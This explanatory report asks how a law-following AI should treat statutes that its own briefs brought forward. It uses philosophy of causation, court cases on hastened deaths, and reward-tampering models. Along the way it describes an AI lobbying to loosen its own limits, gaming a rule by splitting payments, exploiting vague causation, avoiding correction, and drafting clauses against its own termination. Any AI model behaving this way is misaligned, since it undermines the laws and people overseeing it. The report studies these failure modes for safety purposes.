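# How a law-following AI should treat laws that its influence only brought forward

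## How an AI can bring a law forward, and why it might discount the result

A law-following AI is an AI system designed to obey human law, even when breaking it would serve the system's user or its task. AI systems have begun to help change the law, for instance by drafting bills, so a law-following AI may become subject to a law it helped to pass. Sometimes the law would never have existed without the AI. If legislators would have passed it anyway some years later, it is a hastened law. The AI could follow a hastened law from the day it passed, from the day it would have passed without the AI's help, or not at all.

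*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues in the Fordham Law Review, makes the fullest case for building AI agents that follow the law. It concerns agents that can do anything at a computer that a human expert can do. An agent that is merely loyal, which the article calls an "AI henchman", will break the law whenever this helps the person it works for and the risk is low enough. A henchman may still keep most laws, much as a drug smuggler drives under the speed limit to avoid a traffic stop. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders even when nobody would find out. The article presses its case hardest for agents that exercise government power, since immunity rules often shield officials and the state from lawsuits. It gives priority to criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law rather than asking for perfect obedience to every statute, and it would let an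 agent run some legal risk where the law is unclear.

Earlier writers on the subject mostly imagined programmers translating a small, fixed set of rules into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors want a more general agent that reads the law in ordinary language, looks up the current text and keeps track of amendments. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the attractions of using law as a standard for AI. When a legislature amends or repeals a statute, the standard changes too, although engineers still have to make sure that the system takes in the change. This also creates the problem discussed here, because an agent that looks up the current statute can gain freedom when the statute changes, while an agent with a limit fixed in its code cannot.

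### Agents that help write their own rules

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) distinguishes several legal roles for AI agents. They are in practice subjects of law, because their actions either comply with it or break it. They are consumers of law when they use contracts and courts, and producers and enforcers of law when they write, interpret or administer it. The difficulty is that these roles can overlap. In Kolt's example, an agent involved in regulating cryptocurrency could draft lenient rules or enforce existing ones loosely, and so make its own online transactions easier.

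AI models have already helped write rules for their own behavior on a small scale, though the rules were a company's and not a state's. Anthropic's "constitution", which guides how its Claude models behave, credits several Claude models as contributors alongside five employees, and the models wrote the first draft of many passages. Kolt points out that the models didn't need to strategize to do this, since the company invited them to contribute. An AI can likewise change when a statute is enacted just by doing the work that legislators asked of it.

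Kolt calls the result "dizzyingly circular" because the agents write the law that is supposed to restrain them. Kolt and colleagues add that elected legislators have a recognised right to make rules, while an AI system that in effect writes its own has none. They compare the situation with regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulator, and with "legal endogeneity", in which the organisations that a law targets end up controlling it. They suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and keeping humans able to intervene, which would restrict what legislatures may use AI for. Discounting, examined below, leaves legislatures free to use AI's help but changes how the AI behaves afterwards.

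Current AI models can readily write legal text that benefits systems like themselves. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, asked models from six families to draft constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each session, one model played all the members of a debating assembly. The 40 sessions produced 627 clauses. Protection from arbitrary termination and a guaranteed minimum of computing resources were among the most common subjects, and some clauses granted a right to self-modification. Provisions about humans appeared only when the prompt called for them. The study is weak evidence about real legislation, because clauses that protect AI agents are unsurprising when the assignment is to write for AI agents.

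A reader raised this worry in a comment on *Law Following AI 1* (O'Keefe, 2022), an early blog post on law-following AI. The reader feared plans that begin "persuade humans to make everything legal", but also did not want an AI to keep quiet about a very good idea because a technicality made it illegal. Any remedy has to address both concerns. Forbidding an AI to suggest changes in the law would deprive people of useful advice, but letting it benefit from every change it suggests would give it a reason to slant that advice.

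### The resemblance to reward tampering

A closely related problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, is reward tampering, in which the agent gains by changing the measure used to judge it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. One setting determines whether each diamond earns plus one or minus one, and another does the same for rocks. The settings mistakenly reward rocks and penalise diamonds at first, but the agent can correct them by visiting the user's square. It can also flip either setting by walking onto it. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will therefore set both to plus one and collect rocks as well as diamonds, raising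 its score even though each rock counts against it by the designers' standard.

A legal limit can play the same role as the settings. An agent may complete its tasks faster when it does not have to wait for human approval. If the law requires approval for payments above a certain size, the agent does better when that limit rises, just as the agent in the grid does better once rocks count in its favour. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from "gaming", in which an agent exploits a flawed measure without altering it. The same distinction applies here, since an agent that splits one large payment into two small ones to stay under the limit is gaming the rule, while one that gets the limit raised has changed it.

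The comparison with tampering is imperfect in two ways. A statute of this sort constrains the agent rather than scoring it, so a higher limit gives the agent room to act, but whether it gains from that room depends on its task. More seriously, Everitt and colleagues define tampering relative to conditions that the designers assumed would hold, such as the agent leaving the settings alone. Legislatures don't assume that the people they regulate will stay out of lawmaking. Companies and citizens regularly argue for changes to the rules that bind them, and a firm that lobbied for a looser rule may use it as soon as it takes effect. So even if an AI benefits from a bill it contributed to, its contribution is tampering only if someone has decided that the AI should not influence its own legal limits.

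### Discounting the AI's own influence

Discounting is one way to carry out that decision. When the AI works out which rules to follow, it ignores the legal changes it caused. It follows the law of the no-influence path, which is the course legislation would have taken without the AI's influence.

Under the definition Everitt and colleagues use, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn increases its reward. Discounting removes the reward but not the ability. The AI can still write a brief that gets the limit raised, but the higher limit does not let the AI do anything more, so it has no stake of its own in the outcome. Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar formal design, in which an agent pursues the reward function that would have existed had it followed a fixed, safe policy. Little has been published on applying this approach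 to statutes, and the step from reward functions to laws is an inference here, not a result of theirs.

The closest discussion in legal scholarship concerns courts. O'Keefe and colleagues consider an AI that decides whether an action is legal by predicting how a court would rule, and they ask what it may assume about its own influence on the case. They say it should not count on bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence, committing perjury, or persuading the President to grant a pardon. These might change the outcome of the case, but not whether the conduct was lawful. They compare the AI to a federal judge who has to predict how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law, and who may not base that prediction on the fact that the swing justice takes bribes. In 2022, O'Keefe had similarly said that the AI should ask how a fair dispute would be decided if everyone knew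 the facts, not how likely it is to face a penalty.

A discount on statutes goes well beyond this, because most of the influences on that list are crimes or abuses, and writing an accurate brief is neither. An amendment that passes also changes the law itself, whereas a bribed judge gives a false answer about what the law is. Discounting lawful influence on legislation therefore needs a further argument, and the most obvious candidate is the concern about incentives.

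Discounting a law is different from annulling it. *Law-Following AI* suggests that Congress could void any official action "substantially traceable to" an AI agent, unless someone had shown before deployment that the agent was law-following. Annulment removes the action's legal effect for everybody, whereas a discounted amendment stays in force for every person and company, and only the AI that influenced it behaves differently.

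### Brought about, hastened, or unaffected

To discount anything, the AI has to compare what happened with the no-influence path. The comparison depends on one quantity, the delay, which is the time between a law's actual enactment and its enactment on the no-influence path.

- The AI *brought the law about* if the law would never have passed without its influence. The delay is infinite.
- The AI *hastened* the law if it would have passed later without that influence. The delay is some finite stretch of time, such as eighteen months or four years.
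- The AI *made no difference to the date* if the law would have passed on the same day regardless, perhaps because a majority had already settled on it. The delay is zero.

An AI can work hard on a bill and still belong under the last heading, because effort doesn't always have influence. From here on, this report assumes that the AI's influence did change the date. The question is then what an AI should do about a law that would have passed later without it.

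### The payment example

This report uses one example throughout. An AI system makes payments on behalf of an organisation, and the law requires human approval for any payment above 10,000, in whatever currency. Legislators are considering an amendment that would raise the limit to 50,000, and the AI writes briefs that help it pass. The briefs are accurate and nobody breaks the law. The amendment passes after 1 year and takes effect at once. Without the briefs, it would have passed in the same form after 5 years, so they brought it forward by 4 years. In year 3, the AI must make a payment of 20,000. Does it need human approval?

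There are three ways for it to treat the hastened law.

*Treating as absent* means the AI acts as if the amendment had never passed and never would. It keeps to the 10,000 limit permanently, so it asks for approval in year 3 and would still ask in year 30.

*Treating as delayed* means the AI acts as if the amendment took effect on the date it would have passed without AI influence. The AI treats the limit as 10,000 until year 5 and 50,000 afterwards. It asks for approval to make the payment in year 3, but would make the same payment in year 6 without asking.

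*Treating as valid* means the AI follows the amendment from its actual date, whatever part the AI played in passing it. The limit has been 50,000 since year 1, so the AI pays.

An amendment like this is a loosening amendment, because it permits the AI to do something that was forbidden. A tightening amendment does the opposite. In a tightening version of the example, the dates and briefs stay the same, but the amendment lowers the limit from 10,000 to 5,000, and the payment due in year 3 is 7,000. The AI could make that payment alone under the old limit but needs approval under the new one.

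| Treatment | Loosening: 20,000 in year 3 | Loosening: 20,000 in year 6 | Tightening: 7,000 in year 3 | Tightening: 7,000 in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As absent | Asks for approval | Asks for approval | Pays without asking | Pays without asking |
| As delayed | Asks for approval | Pays without asking | Pays without asking | Asks for approval |
| As valid | Pays without asking | Pays without asking | Asks for approval | Asks for approval |

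In year 3, an AI acts the same way whether it treats the amendment as absent or as delayed. Its conduct differs only after year 5, by which time the amendment would have been law even without the AI's influence. Whether discounting the amendment breaks the law in force depends on the variant. With the higher limit, an AI that discounts the amendment asks for an approval that no statute requires, but with the lower limit, it makes a payment of 7,000 that the statute forbids without approval.

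## Whether hastening counts as causing, according to philosophers and courts

In the payment example, the AI's briefs moved the amendment from year 5 to year 1. If the briefs did not cause the amendment, the AI has nothing to discount and may use the new limit at once. If they did, the AI still needs to know whether it caused the whole amendment or only its first four years in force. Philosophers have debated whether hastening an event counts as causing it, mostly using examples about forest fires. Courts have had to settle both questions in cases about people who were already ill when somebody hurt them. None of these philosophers or judges was writing about AI or legislation, so every conclusion here about the amendment is inferred from their reasoning.

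### The simple test and the date of an event

Under the simplest test of causation, the counterfactual test, C caused E if E would not have occurred without C. Hume gave a version of it in 1748, and David Lewis built a full theory on it in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). The test gives clear answers at the extremes. The briefs caused the amendment if it would never have passed without them, and did not if it would have passed at the same time anyway.

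If the law would have been enacted in year 5 without the briefs, whether they caused its enactment in year 1 depends on whether the later enactment would have been the same event. If it would have been the same event, it would have happened anyway, and the briefs did not cause it. If it would have been a different event, the year 1 enactment would never have happened without the briefs, and they did cause it. Philosophers call an event "fragile" if it could not have occurred at another time or in another manner, and "robust" if it could.

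Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, gives a reason to treat events as at least somewhat fragile. He imagines that he falls onto a lamp at midnight and breaks it, although something else would have destroyed the lamp within the year. His fall plainly caused the lamp's destruction, but it passes the simple test only if the destruction at midnight is a different event from a destruction months later. Too much fragility, however, turns almost everything into a cause. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, recalls his example of a poison that works more slowly on a full stomach. Dinner changes the time of the victim's death, so if the death is fragile, dinner caused it. By the same reasoning, a clerk who moves a vote from Monday to Tuesday has caused the law.

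Lewis concludes that nobody has decided how much delay makes an event a different event, and that speakers may assume different answers on different occasions. This ambiguity is harmless in conversation, but an AI told to ignore the laws it caused could exploit it. The AI could keep the benefit of a loosening amendment by treating it as one that would have happened anyway, and escape the burden of a tightening amendment by treating it as one that would never have happened without the AI's influence.

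Lewis's 1973 theory handles some cases with a backup cause, but it does not help with hastened laws. It lets causation run along a chain in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose two assassins take aim and one stands down when she sees the other fire. Once the bullet is in the air, there is no backup, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the assassin who fired. But suppose instead that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock is on its way the whole time, so at no step does the shattering depend on Suzy's. A hastened law is like the second case, because the legislators who would have raised the limit in year 5 remain set to do so until they find it already at 50,000.

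### Bennett's asymmetry

In Bennett's best-known example, a forest has heavy rain in April and electrical storms in May and June. Lightning starts a fire in June, but without the rain the forest would have caught fire in May. If the date is essential to a fire, the June fire would not have occurred without the rain, so the rain caused it. Bennett thinks no theory should persuade anyone that the rain caused the fire. Yet people readily say that lightning caused a fire without asking whether the forest would have burned some other day. Hastening a fire counts as causing it, but delaying one does not.

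Bennett supports this with a guessing game. He tells you that a movement of his changed when a stone fell off a wall, and asks whether informed observers would say that he caused the fall. You can't guess until he tells you whether the stone would otherwise have fallen later, in which case they would probably say yes, or earlier, in which case they would probably say no. Bennett explains that to cause a fire is to make it the case that something burns at a certain time "rather than later or never".

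By that definition, the briefs caused the amendment, since they made the limit rise in year 1 rather than later. The definition also doesn't distinguish laws that an AI hastened from laws that it brought about, even if it hastened them by only one day.

Bennett used the asymmetry to attack counterfactual theories of causation. He imagines a pebble on a wall that a wrecking ball is about to hit. In one version, he kicks the pebble off just before the ball arrives. In another, someone pushes him, he misses, and the ball knocks the pebble off a moment later. His kick caused the early fall, so on the counterfactual theory that fall would not have occurred without the kick, and the late fall must be a different event. The push did not cause the late fall, because it only delayed it, so on the same theory the late fall would have occurred without the push. But without the push the pebble would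 have fallen early, so the two falls must be the same event, which contradicts the first conclusion. Bennett blamed the theory, though he later abandoned the asymmetry, as Lewis notes.

The asymmetry has an odd result for discounting. Suppose the AI's briefs push a tightening amendment back from year 1 to year 5. An AI that followed Bennett's definition would conclude that it had only delayed the law, so it had caused nothing it needed to discount. But its briefs let it make payments of 7,000 without approval for four more years, so it gains as much as an AI that brings a looser limit forward. If the purpose of discounting is to remove the AI's stake in legislation, delays have to count too, even though people don't say that rain causes a fire by delaying it.

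### Prevention and influence

Penelope Mackie proposed in 1992 that the asymmetry arises because hastening and delaying relate differently to preventing. The April rain delayed the fire by preventing one in May. Lewis, citing her discussion, suggests that people overlook the possibility that one event could both prevent an early version of something and cause a later one, so if they think they have to choose, they say "prevented". Mackie was inclined to think that delayers are causes and that it only sounds strange to say so. Neither of her options gives a reason to doubt that an ordinary hastener is a cause, so the briefs still count as a cause of the amendment.

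Lewis's 2000 theory avoids the question of whether a later event would have been the same one. L. A. Paul had proposed in 1998 that an effect depends on a cause if, without the cause, it would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later. Lewis saw no reason to leave out effects that would have occurred earlier or in a different manner. His definition of influence matches a range of ways C might have gone somewhat differently (C1, C2 and so on) with a range of ways E might have gone (E1, E2 and so on), at least some of which differ from each other. C influences E if E1 would have occurred given C1, E2 given C2, and so on through a substantial range. C causes E if a chain of such influence runs from C to E.

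The briefs easily meet this test for causation. Without them, the amendment would have passed in year 5. With weaker briefs, it might have passed in year 3, and with briefs that argued for a limit of 40,000, it might have included that figure. Whether, when and how the amendment passed all depended on what the AI wrote. An AI that delayed an amendment would count as a cause of its passage for the same reason.

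Critics object that Lewis counts far too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rain and the dinner as examples. Both affect the time and manner of what follows, but common sense counts neither as a cause. Lewis replies that people may ignore negligible differences, and that influence comes in degrees. This explains why we can ignore a distant planet's gravitational pull on Suzy's rock, but a month's delay to a fire is not negligible.

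The breadth of Lewis's theory matters in practice for an AI that legislators use widely. An AI that tidied a bill's wording influenced how the bill passed, even if it did not change the date. If the AI had to ignore every law it had caused in Lewis's sense, it might soon have few recent statutes left to follow. The delay is a narrower measure, because it is zero for a bill whose date the AI did not change.

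### Hasteners that are not causes

In 2018 Caroline Touborg offered an explanation under which some hasteners are not causes. She starts from robust events, such as the burning of this forest on whatever date, and asks how secure they are, meaning how hard it would have been for them not to occur. A goal from a free kick that would have gone wide with the slightest change is less secure than a goal from a shot at the middle of an empty net. More exactly, an event's security at a given moment is the distance between the actual state of the world at that moment and the nearest state from which, under the same laws of nature, the event would never follow.

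An earlier event may then be a cause of a later one if the later event would have been less secure without it. If the later event would have been just as secure, the earlier one is irrelevant. If the later event would have been more secure, it happened in spite of the earlier one.

Suppose lightning strikes the forest in May and again in June, and the May strike starts the fire. The forest would have escaped burning only if neither strike had happened. Without the May strike, only the June strike would have had to be absent. So the May strike made the burning more secure, and people call it a cause. But the April rain removed one of the forest's two chances to burn, so the forest burned in spite of it.

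Hastening and security usually go together, but not always. In one of Touborg's cases, adapted from Mackie, Suzy plans a trip to Greece in October. A change in her teaching schedule rules October out, so she goes in September. The change hastened her trip, but she went in spite of it. In another case, Suzy turns a lever that sends a train down the slightly shorter of two tracks, and it arrives five minutes early. The train would have arrived just as surely on the other track, and turning the lever seems irrelevant to whether it arrived.

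The payment amendment can take any of these forms. If the briefs won over legislators in year 1 while the later majority was still on its way, they resemble the May lightning and may count as a cause. Suppose instead that supporters of the higher limit planned to wait for year 5, when they expected a large majority, but an AI helping to draft the legislative calendar filled the year 5 session with other business. The supporters then rushed the amendment through in year 1 by a single vote. The AI hastened the amendment, but it passed in spite of what the AI did. Or suppose a higher limit was due to go into a routine bill in year 5, and the AI suggested putting it into a routine bill in year 1 that was equally certain to pass. That suggestion resembles the lever and is irrelevant to whether the limit rose.

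| Account | Briefs win votes and bring the amendment forward | A full calendar closes the later date and brings it forward | Briefs put an amendment back from year 1 to year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple test, date essential | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Simple test, date not essential | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Bennett (1987) | Cause | Cause | Usually not a cause |
| Lewis (2000) | Cause | Cause | Cause |
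| Touborg (2018) | Cause | Not a cause | Usually not a cause |

In the ordinary case, Bennett, Lewis and Touborg all count the briefs as a cause, while the robust form of the simple test does not. They disagree with each other about the calendar case and about delays. In the calendar case the AI still has the higher limit four years early, just as it does when its briefs win votes. An AI that discounted only what it caused in Touborg's sense could gain those four years by closing off the later date instead of arguing for the earlier one, even though her distinction may well capture how people talk about causes.

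All three rely on their own sense of what a competent speaker would say. Experiments cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia show that people's causal judgments vary with context. For instance, if a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers, many people say that only the gardener's failure killed the flowers. But this tests which of several missing actions people pick out, not how they judge an event that would have happened later anyway.

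### Hastening a death

Courts have been less hesitant than philosophers to treat hastening as causing. In *McCahill v. New York Transportation Company* (1911), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, a taxicab had struck a man named McCahill and broken his thigh. He died in hospital two days later of delirium tremens, a severe delirium that afflicts heavy drinkers. A doctor testified that the injury had "precipitated, not induced" the attack and that McCahill might have had it anyway. The court still held the taxi company responsible for his death. Judge Hiscock wrote that a person who negligently hastens a death cannot escape responsibility because disease would probably have killed the victim later, though the likelihood of a later death would matter in setting the damages.

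Both opinions in the case rely on criminal law, which has long treated hastening a death as homicide. Hiscock quotes Matthew Hale's treatise on the crown's criminal law, in which Hale considers a man with perhaps half a year to live. Whoever wounds him and so hastens his end commits homicide, because "an offender of such a nature shall not apportion his own wrong". Judge Vann adds a passage from a California case, according to which it is still homicide to poison a tuberculosis patient who cannot live another day. The English case that lawyers usually cite for the rule is *R v Dyson* (1908).

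Later judges have applied the rule even where nobody could tell which of two injuries was fatal. In *People v. Cox*, a 1951 Colorado case reproduced by CounselStack, a driver hit a man who may already have been fatally injured in an earlier accident. The court said this alone would not absolve the driver. Neglect can also count as causing death. In *R v Instan*, described in a Gosport Independent Panel document, a woman kept food from a sick person in her care and sought no medical help. The judges upheld her manslaughter conviction because her neglect had hastened the death.

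These homicide cases show that courts can hold someone fully responsible for hastening a death by even a short interval, but not that they must treat hastening the same way outside homicide. Death is a special case because everyone dies. Every killing only hastens a death, so if hastening did not count, there could be no homicide. Bennett kept deaths out of his examples for this reason. A bill, by contrast, may never pass at all, so a legal system could coherently distinguish between laws that somebody brought about and laws that somebody hastened.

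### Paying for the interval

Damages work differently from guilt, because a court has to measure the loss. In the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co* (1932), a boy of 14 lost his balance on a bridge girder, grabbed an electric wire to save himself and died from the current. The company had reason to know that boys climbed there, and the court refused to end the case in the company's favour. But the boy was already falling when he touched the wire, and if the fall would have killed him, the current shortened his life by only moments. According to Casebriefs' summary of the case, a jury has to decide whether any damages are due if the victim would have died or suffered serious injury regardless.

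Two decisions of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, concern harm that a later event would have produced anyway. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a driver had hit a man with his car, leaving him with a stiff leg and a lower earning capacity. Three years later, before the man's claim came to trial, a robber shot him in the same leg and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that the shooting had ended the effects of the accident, so he owed nothing for the time after it. The Lords disagreed. Lord Reid said that a man is compensated for what he can no longer do, not for the stiff leg itself, and that a disability can have two causes. A later event reduces what the first wrongdoer owes only if it lessens the disability or shortens the time for which the victim suffers it.

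Lord Pearson pointed out that the victim would be undercompensated if the driver's liability ended with the shooting. Suppose the accident cut the man's weekly earnings from x to y, and the shooting cut them from y to z. The robbers would owe only the drop from y to z, because they shot a man who was already lame. Nobody would owe the drop from x to y after the shooting, so the second injury would reduce the man's compensation for the first.

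The House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Jobling v Associated Dairies Ltd* (1981). A worker slipped in 1973 and hurt his back, which halved his earning capacity. By the end of 1976, an unrelated spinal disease had left him unable to work at all. The trial judge awarded him £6,825 for earnings lost after that point, but the Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal that his employer did not owe it. Lord Wilberforce doubted the theory of concurrent causes that Lord Reid had used in *Baker*. He preferred the more practical argument that courts already reduce awards for future earnings because anyone might fall ill, so they should take into account an illness that has arrived by the time of the trial. He also doubted that any general rule would be fair in all such cases. According to LawTeacher's *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, a page updated in March 2026, *Jobling* remains good law, and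 *Baker* applies only to its particular facts, in which the later event was itself a wrong.

In the payment example, the majority that would have raised the limit in year 5 resembles the disease in *Jobling* because it would have formed in the ordinary course of events and without anyone's wrongdoing. By analogy, the AI's effect on the limit lasts from year 1 to year 5.

*Baker* is relevant if the later change would have come from another AI. Suppose a second system, perhaps a copy of the first, would have written briefs that got the limit raised in year 5. It could be argued that the first AI's effect ended in year 5, when the second would have succeeded anyway, and that the second changed nothing because the higher limit was already law. Neither would then have anything to discount after year 5, although without AI the limit would still be 10,000. This is another form of Lord Pearson's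 gap. Closing it requires deciding whether the no-influence path leaves out one system's influence or the influence of every similar system.

### How courts fix an acceleration period

In *Baker* and *Jobling* the later event had happened by the time of the trial, so the judges knew its date. No one can look up when a hastened law would otherwise have passed, because once legislators have passed the amendment in year 1, they have no reason to pass it again in year 5. Lawyers face the same difficulty when an accident sets off a condition that was developing anyway. A doctor estimates when the same symptoms would have appeared without the accident, and the person at fault pays for the time between, called the acceleration period.

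A 2006 judgment about a Mr Chambers, reproduced by Old Square Chambers (2020), shows how rough the estimate can be. He had a degenerating disc in his back, and accidents had made it protrude. A medical expert thought he would probably have developed similar symptoms within ten years anyway. The expert admitted that it was "impossible to be precise", but suggested an acceleration of three years, a figure that does not follow from the ten-year forecast. Some claims involve a longer period. In *Widlake v BAA Plc*, published by the National Archives, a woman who had fallen accepted that her back would have deteriorated anyway, but argued that the fall had brought this forward by five years.

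Doctors have grounds for choosing a longer or shorter period. The Solicitors Journal's *Acceleration from an orthopaedic perspective* lists several that point to a shorter one, including earlier symptoms of the same kind, a low-force accident, and scans that show marked degeneration but no structural injury. The article counts up to two or three years as a short period and three to six as a moderate one, but acknowledges that these figures have little scientific basis.

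Judges have disagreed over how to handle the uncertainty. In *Smithurst v Sealant Construction Services Ltd* (2011), the trial judge found that an accident at work had brought a man's back trouble forward by two years. His solicitors, Rogers and Norton (2011), report that the Court of Appeal agreed with their legal argument that a court should assess future loss by weighing the chances of what might have happened. But it upheld the two-year finding, because an acceleration period was an accepted, if rough, way of doing so.

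The two methods can give very different results. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a man's back would have failed after two years and a 40% chance that it would have lasted ten. A judge who considers only the most likely outcome awards two years of losses, while one who weighs both outcomes by their probability awards 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 years. A single acceleration period is fair only if whoever chooses it has already allowed for the less likely outcomes.

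Mondaq's *Pre existing conditions principles of causation revisited* quotes the Australian rule from *Purkess v Crittenden* on who must produce evidence. The claimant must prove that the accident probably caused the incapacity, and a defendant who says the incapacity would have happened anyway must bring evidence of that. If AI developers borrowed this rule, an AI would need some evidence of when a looser limit would have become law without its influence before using that limit on the ground that it would be law by now.

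Some police pension claims also raise the possibility that hastening is not enough. British officers can receive an injury award if an injury on duty has permanently disabled them. In *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v The PMAB and Walther* (2013), a judgment published by NARPO, an association of retired officers, a doctor refused an award because the injury had only brought the officer's disablement forward by 18 months to 2 years. The officer won an appeal, and the police commissioner then challenged that decision in court. In a similar dispute summarised by Casemine, the claimant argued that only whether he was disabled when the doctor assessed him mattered. The other side replied that the injury had to be the reason the disablement was permanent, and cited a 2002 case in which acceleration had not been enough.

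Both arguments make sense because they describe the effect differently. An injury can be the reason an officer cannot work this year without being the reason he will never work again. Likewise, the briefs are the reason the limit is 50,000 in year 3, but not in year 30.

### From injuries to statutes

The court decisions support separating responsibility from the size of the effect. The taxi company was fully responsible for hastening McCahill's death, but the court still expected his drinking to affect the damages. Similarly, an AI can be fully responsible for bringing an amendment forward by four years, even though it changed the law only for those four years. That fits treating the amendment as if it had passed four years later better than treating it as if it had never passed, though the choice also depends on the incentives each treatment gives the AI.

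The comparison with statutes has limits. Most of the defendants in these cases had done something wrong, and the law held them responsible for it. The AI in the payment example has done nothing wrong, so Hale's rule that an offender may not divide up his own wrong doesn't apply to it. A change in the law also isn't a harm in the way that a death is. A higher payment limit may be a good idea, and getting it four years early may benefit everyone it affects.

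Legislators also choose whether to pass an amendment, whereas a disc degenerates without anyone deciding that it should. They could have rejected the briefs, and they can still repeal the amendment in year 2. Jonathan Schaffer has suggested that hasteners strike people as causes because they close off chances to intervene, whereas delayers leave those chances open. If so, hastening a law should seem less like causing it than hastening a death does, because the law's opponents can still fight it.

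Passing a law early can also change what comes later. When courts use an acceleration period, they assume that after, say, three years the back would have been in the same state even without the injury. But if companies work for four years under a higher limit, legislators in year 5 may want to raise it again, or may have seen enough fraud to lower it. This problem doesn't arise in the payment example, where it is stipulated that the amendment would have passed in the same form. In a real case, the AI's influence might continue past the date when the law would otherwise have passed.

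Dates are also harder to estimate for laws. A doctor has seen many degenerating backs, but each bill has its own sponsors, opponents and crises, and records of past votes are of limited help in judging a particular bill. Lewis thought that over any long interval, historical counterfactuals are so speculative "that nothing much can be known" about what depended on what. He took this as a reason for historians to trace the chain of events that actually occurred. Tracing that chain may be enough to show that the briefs helped to pass the amendment, but it cannot show in which year the amendment would have passed without them.

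Finally, a court can adjust damages to reflect its uncertainty. It can award 5.2 years of lost earnings even if nobody believes that 5.2 years is the true figure. But in year 3, the AI either asks a human to approve the payment of 20,000 or sends it.

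## Formal models of agents that ignore their own influence

An AI that must send a payment of 20,000 in year 3 needs a definite rule for which limit to apply. Researchers have written such rules for agents whose actions can change the standard used to score them. These agents push rocks around a grid, recommend articles or advise a single user. None has to obey a statute, so we infer from this work how the rules would apply to the payment amendment. In these models, an agent observes the state of the world at each time step, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions.

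### Judging the future by today's standard

One design goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was working on agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that scores them. Everitt and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimization. An ordinary agent at time $k$ tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that time, and $m$ is the last step. Schmidhuber's agent maximises

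$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The only change is that $\Theta_k$ replaces $\Theta_t$. The agent scores the whole future by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards.

If the law takes the place of the reward function, an AI in year 0 judges every plan by the 10,000 limit. A plan to get the limit raised and then send 20,000 without approval counts as a plan to break the law, so the briefs don't help. But the AI repeats the calculation as time passes. In year 3 it applies the current limit of 50,000 and sends the 20,000 without approval. It treats the amendment as valid even though it had no motive to hasten it.

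Such an agent's standard changes over time. If the agent takes this into account, it expects in year 0 to make later payments that break today's law, which gives it a reason to stop the amendment. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that plans this way avoids the user, who would correct its mistaken settings, and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if today's reward function would guide all its later actions. It neither avoids the user nor tampers with the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds as the designers intended. A law-following AI would have to plan like this second agent, or it would have a motive to resist every change to the laws that bind it.

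This result also requires the reward function to be "private", meaning it does not directly affect the rest of the world. A statute is not private, because it applies to other companies too. When the limit rises, they can pay their suppliers faster, and the AI's organisation may be one of those suppliers. So an AI that kept to the old limit for its own payments could still gain from the amendment.

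### Leaving the law out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) deal with this wider kind of gain in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what they want for it and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. Their examples include political beliefs and market prices. They also mention roles that are deliberately kept separate. Judges, for example, may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. The payment limit could be delicate for a similar reason, since legislators are supposed to set it and the AI to follow it.

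Their method relies on a test for instrumental goals from *Agent Incentives* (2021), which calls them "instrumental control incentives". In a causal diagram, an agent can have such an incentive over something only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through that thing to the reward. In the payment example, the chain runs from the briefs to the limit to the payments that the AI can make alone.

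A path-specific objective removes this chain from the score without removing it from the world. The designers choose a default action, such as writing no briefs, and work out how the delicate part of the world would develop after it. They then score each real action as if the delicate part had developed in that way. In symbols, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

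which is the total reward if the agent takes $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, while the delicate part $Z$ takes the values it would have had after the default action $\bar a$.

Suppose the higher limit gives the AI 3 points a year, writing the briefs subtracts 1 point, and the AI plans ten years ahead. Without the briefs, it has the higher limit for the last five years and scores 15. With them, it has the higher limit for nine years and scores 27 − 1 = 26, so an ordinary agent writes the briefs. Under the path-specific objective, the AI calculates both scores as if the limit rises in year 5, which gives 15 without the briefs and 14 with them. It then writes them only if it has some other reason, such as a request from the legislators.

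### Three forecasts of the law

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways, which they call baselines, to estimate the natural course of the delicate part. Each implies a different forecast of the payment limit.

With a *fixed state*, the designers hold the delicate part at a recorded value, such as its value when the agent started work. An AI that began in year 0 would keep to the 10,000 limit permanently. This goes much further than treating the hastened amendment as absent, because the AI ignores every amendment, not only those it hastened. If legislators lowered the limit to 5,000 after a fraud scandal, with no help from any AI, this AI would still pay 7,000 without approval. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a fixed state only where they expect relatively little change.

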